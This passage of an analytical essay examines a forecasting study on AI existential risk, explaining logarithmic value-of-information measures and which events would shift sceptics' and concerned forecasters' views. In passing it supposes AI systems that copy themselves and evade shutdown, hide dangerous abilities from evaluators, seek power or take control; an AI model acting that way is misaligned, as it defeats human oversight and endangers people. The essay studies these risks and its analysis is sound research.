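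The institute used a different measure of value of information, based on logarithms. It begins with the gain from replacing an old estimate with a new one:

gain(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The gain is how much a forecaster would expect that score to improve by switching to the new estimate, if the new estimate is right. The value of information averages the gain over the two outcomes:

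value of information = P(event) × gain(if event, now) + P(no event) × gain(if no event, now)

With logarithms to base 10, the value of information in the example is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. More than four-fifths of this comes from the fall to 6.2 per cent, although both outcomes contribute equally to the average shift. The logarithmic measure gives extra weight to changes that bring someone close to certainty. If an event had a 50 per cent chance of happening and moved the same person to 17.5 or 32.5 per cent depending on whether it happened, the average shift would still be 7.5 points, but the value of information would be only about half as large.

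Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they thought a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 per cent, and many of their participants gave very low probabilities. They also compared each event with the best possible source of information, an oracle who reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The next table adds their matching example of a sceptic.

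| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Estimate if the event happens (20% chance) | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Average shift | 7.5 points | 0.9 points |
| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Share of the oracle's value | 5% | 9% |

The concerned participant's estimate moves eight times as far in points, but the sceptic's event is nearly twice as informative when each is measured against the oracle. Each event is the best question for a typical member of that group. Calling such a question "5 per cent as informative as an oracle" understates how far it can move an estimate. An oracle would move a 25 per cent estimate by 37.5 points on average, and the concerned participant's event moves it a fifth as far.

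An event has no value of information for someone if it wouldn't change their estimate. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code, a sceptic called Eve gives a set of serious cyberattacks a 15 per cent chance of happening. Eve puts the risk of catastrophe at 3 per cent whether or not they happen, so their value of information for Eve is zero.

### Value of discrimination

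A question can teach each side a great deal without bringing the two sides closer. To measure convergence, the institute defined the disagreement between two people as the gain from moving from the first estimate to the second, plus the gain from moving back. The value of discrimination is how much this disagreement should shrink:

value of discrimination = disagreement now − (*c* × disagreement if event + (1 − *c*) × disagreement if no event)

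Here *c* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event. The institute converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the square root and converts back to a probability. If the formula gives a positive result, the two people should end up closer together, and if it gives a negative one, further apart.

The question about METR did best on this measure. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Blake, at 0.20 per cent, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9 per cent, whose share of disagreement removed was the median among pairs. Blake gives a 15 per cent chance that evaluators will report the three abilities and Yael gives 31.5 per cent, so *c* is 22.2 per cent. If evaluators do report them, Blake would move to 0.22 per cent and Yael to 30.5 per cent; otherwise, they would move to 0.196 and 19.4 per cent. Their disagreement, now 0.493, would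 rise to 0.696 after a "yes" and fall to 0.401 after a "no". The average weighted by *c* is 0.466, about 5 per cent lower than now.

Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a fall in the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Averaging the two possible gaps in percentage points, weighted by probability, gives about 21.7, so the expected fall is about one point rather than 1.2.

Even that depends on whose probability one uses. With Yael's 31.5 per cent, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today, because Yael can't expect to become less worried on average and Blake hardly moves. With Blake's 15 per cent, the expected gap shrinks by nearly two points. All the expected convergence therefore comes from giving some weight to Blake's view that the abilities are unlikely to appear. Yael and Blake would move in the same direction, and the gap would narrow mainly if evaluators found nothing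 and Yael became less worried.

### Different questions for different people

The table below gives results for eight of the questions due by 2030. All the figures are medians, so those in one row may come from different people. A negative number in the last column means the gap would widen.

| Event | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Share of oracle's value, concerned | Share of oracle's value, sceptics | Disagreement removed |
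|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators report the three abilities | 25% / 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 2.43% | 0 | −10.33% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 0 | 0.45% | 0 |
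| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 2.04% | 0 | 2.11% |
| AI solves one of several famous problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 0.29% | 0 | −1.64% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% / 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.09% |
| The US requires testing of AI before release | 80% / 10% | 0 | 0 | −0.03% |

The concerned group cared most about alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technology and real examples of AI systems seeking power. Topics that dominate public discussion made poor cruxes. More than half of each group saw no connection between US economic growth and the risk of catastrophe, and many said that 4 per cent growth wouldn't be very surprising.

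A topic can still be informative when one question about it ranks low. The concerned group's most informative question, with nearly 9 per cent of the oracle's value, was also about economic growth. It asked whether world output would, in some year by 2070, exceed its previous record by more than 15 per cent. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Vincent saw explosive growth as a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella noticed that the rules excluded output from AI outside human control, and concluded that such growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

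A question on a good topic can also fail because of its wording. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, yet a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of it had no value for the median person in either group. In the concerned group, Ume thought such examples would be easy to produce, and Wesley thought the answer depended entirely on who decided what counted.

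One of these events seems to have happened already. The list of famous problems included the Millennium Prize problems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, arrived in November 2026, though a panel would still have to agree that AI supplied the key steps. Neither group had expected this, and the sceptics had given it twice the probability that the concerned group did. But the median sceptic had said that the event would leave the risk at about 0.1 per cent, and the median concerned participant had said 20 per cent. Citing the proof in a debate about existential risk may therefore impress people without changing their minds.

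### One list or several

Sorting the table by each of its last three columns puts a different question at the top: the ones about alignment researchers, superforecasters and evaluators, respectively. Among the questions due by 2030, the one about alignment researchers is the most informative for the concerned group but uninformative for the median sceptic, and it is the most divisive of all 37 questions. If the researchers don't become less worried, which both groups expect, the concerned group becomes slightly more worried and the sceptics' views don't change. A catalogue that ranked objections only by how well they could bring the two sides together would put this question near the bottom, even though it matters greatly to the concerned group.

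Rosenberg and colleagues report that the groups' top cruxes did not overlap, apart from each group's interest in its own peers. That holds for the raw values, but when questions due by 2030 are ranked by share of the oracle's value, the question about METR comes second for the sceptics and fifth for the concerned group. Counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, it was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while the runner-up was best for only seven. The METR question would be a reasonable choice if a catalogue needed a single first entry, but the order of the rest would still depend on whom the catalogue was for.

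Value of information also depends on the objector's own confidence, which makes it awkward to use for ranking objections. A sceptic who is sure that people will always be able to switch AI off thinks contrary evidence is very unlikely to appear, so that evidence ranks low even if it would change the sceptic's mind a great deal. The median sceptic's estimate of AI risk would rise about thirteenfold, to 1.3 per cent, if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The question of whether this will happen still ranks low, because the median sceptic gives it a 0.25 per cent chance.

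As a remedy, the institute combined the sceptics' changes of estimate with the concerned group's probabilities for the events. This moved the question about METR from eighth place to second on the sceptics' list and increased its median value more than a hundredfold. If the concerned group is right about how likely the finding is, the sceptics have far more to learn from the question than they think. A catalogue could print both values for each objection, and the objections for which they differ most would be good ones to investigate.

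### Eleven people on each side

The groups were so small that a few different recruits could have changed the rankings. To test this, the institute repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the participants, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rankings each time. The concerned group's first two questions stayed near the top. The sceptics' first question ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples, but the order of most of their other questions was largely due to chance.

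The institute also chose participants who disagreed and who would argue well and politely, so their answers aren't a measure of how common a crux is among experts. That would take a survey. Even people in the same group drew opposite conclusions. If evaluators reported the three abilities, five concerned participants would raise their estimates by between 5 and 20 points, but Ume would lower an estimate of 60 per cent to 3, reasoning that a dangerous system would hide its abilities and only a well-aligned one would display them.

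Forecasts of this kind may not be stable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes estimating the chance of catastrophe if AI systems were killing increasing numbers of people, their median was 37 per cent. When they spent an hour on the question, the median was 17 per cent, which was below their starting point. One of them said 6 per cent and another said 90.

People may not know what will change their minds, either. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some of them lowered their estimates substantially that spring because politicians had started to pay attention. Researchers could test this directly by going back to the same 22 people as the events happen or fail to happen, and comparing their new estimates with the ones they predicted. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis offers an early opportunity to do this.

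### Objections that 2030 won't settle

Resolving even the best crux shared by the sceptics and the concerned forecasters would leave about 95 per cent of their disagreement. They differed most on questions that events before 2030 are unlikely to settle, such as whether advanced AI systems will tend to develop dangerous goals and whether it would remain difficult for such systems to kill every human.

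Some of the sceptics' objections can be made precise without becoming testable. Flint argued that an AI would have to consider people worse than worthless to bother exterminating them. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether it would matter if the job took less than 0.1 per cent of the AI's resources. Flint agreed that it would, and Claire, another sceptic, thought that people might well wipe out ants if it took so little effort. In a few messages, the three had found a real crux: the share of its resources an AI would need. But Pascal could connect it only to how much of the economy AI might control after 30 years of extraordinary growth, so a ranking based on forecasts for 2030 would leave it out.

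Much of the gap also came from the choice of outcome and date. When the institute asked about a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being, the median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance of at least one within a thousand years and the median concerned participant gave 40. Before 2100, the figures were 7.6 and 35 per cent, a much smaller ratio than for existential catastrophe. Both groups expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group in 2045 and the sceptics in 2450. "It will take longer than that" is therefore a much stronger objection to a forecast for 2100 than to the core argument.

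The first reader to comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary complained about the focus on extinction. This reader largely shared the concerned group's estimates of extremely bad outcomes, but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than such outcomes overall. If the project had counted permanent loss of control as a catastrophe, the objection that "killing everyone is hard" might have ranked lower, because an AI system could take control without killing everyone.

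A dispute about evidence underlay these differences. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new, and pointed to the extinction of large mammals after people arrived on their continents. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that this dispute explains why weeks of discussion changed so few people's views. A catalogue should include objections such as "this is all theory", even though no single event would answer them.

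### Overlapping cruxes and borrowed opinions

The percentages for different questions can't be added together, because the questions overlap. The ten-minute version of the question about METR would remove 5.7 per cent of the disagreement for its median pair, and the one-hour version 5.4 per cent. Learning both answers wouldn't remove 11 per cent, because they are practically the same answer. Other overlaps are less obvious. For example, if evaluators find that AI systems can copy themselves and evade shutdown, it is also more likely that these systems can write and release better AI software without permission. The institute never asked what participants would think if several events happened together, so nobody can work out how much of the disagreement the whole list would remove. Asking about the three or four highest-ranked questions in pairs would be a manageable start.

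For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This was close to circular for the sceptics, because the question concerned the median superforecaster from the earlier tournament, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters who had taken part in it. The question also confused people, and the institute had to discard four sets of answers, more than for any other question, because the probabilities were inconsistent or implausible.

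Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this was mere conformity. If people whose reasoning you trust become worried, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. One sceptic doubled a forecast because most of the others' were higher, calling it the wisdom of crowds. But before following the alignment researchers, Gus, another sceptic, wanted to know why they had changed their minds. A cataloguer who hears "I'd reconsider if the superforecasters did" should ask what the superforecasters would have to see first, and record that answer as the crux. Otherwise, one piece of evidence that persuades a few respected people, and then everyone who follows them, could look like many independent reasons to change one's mind.
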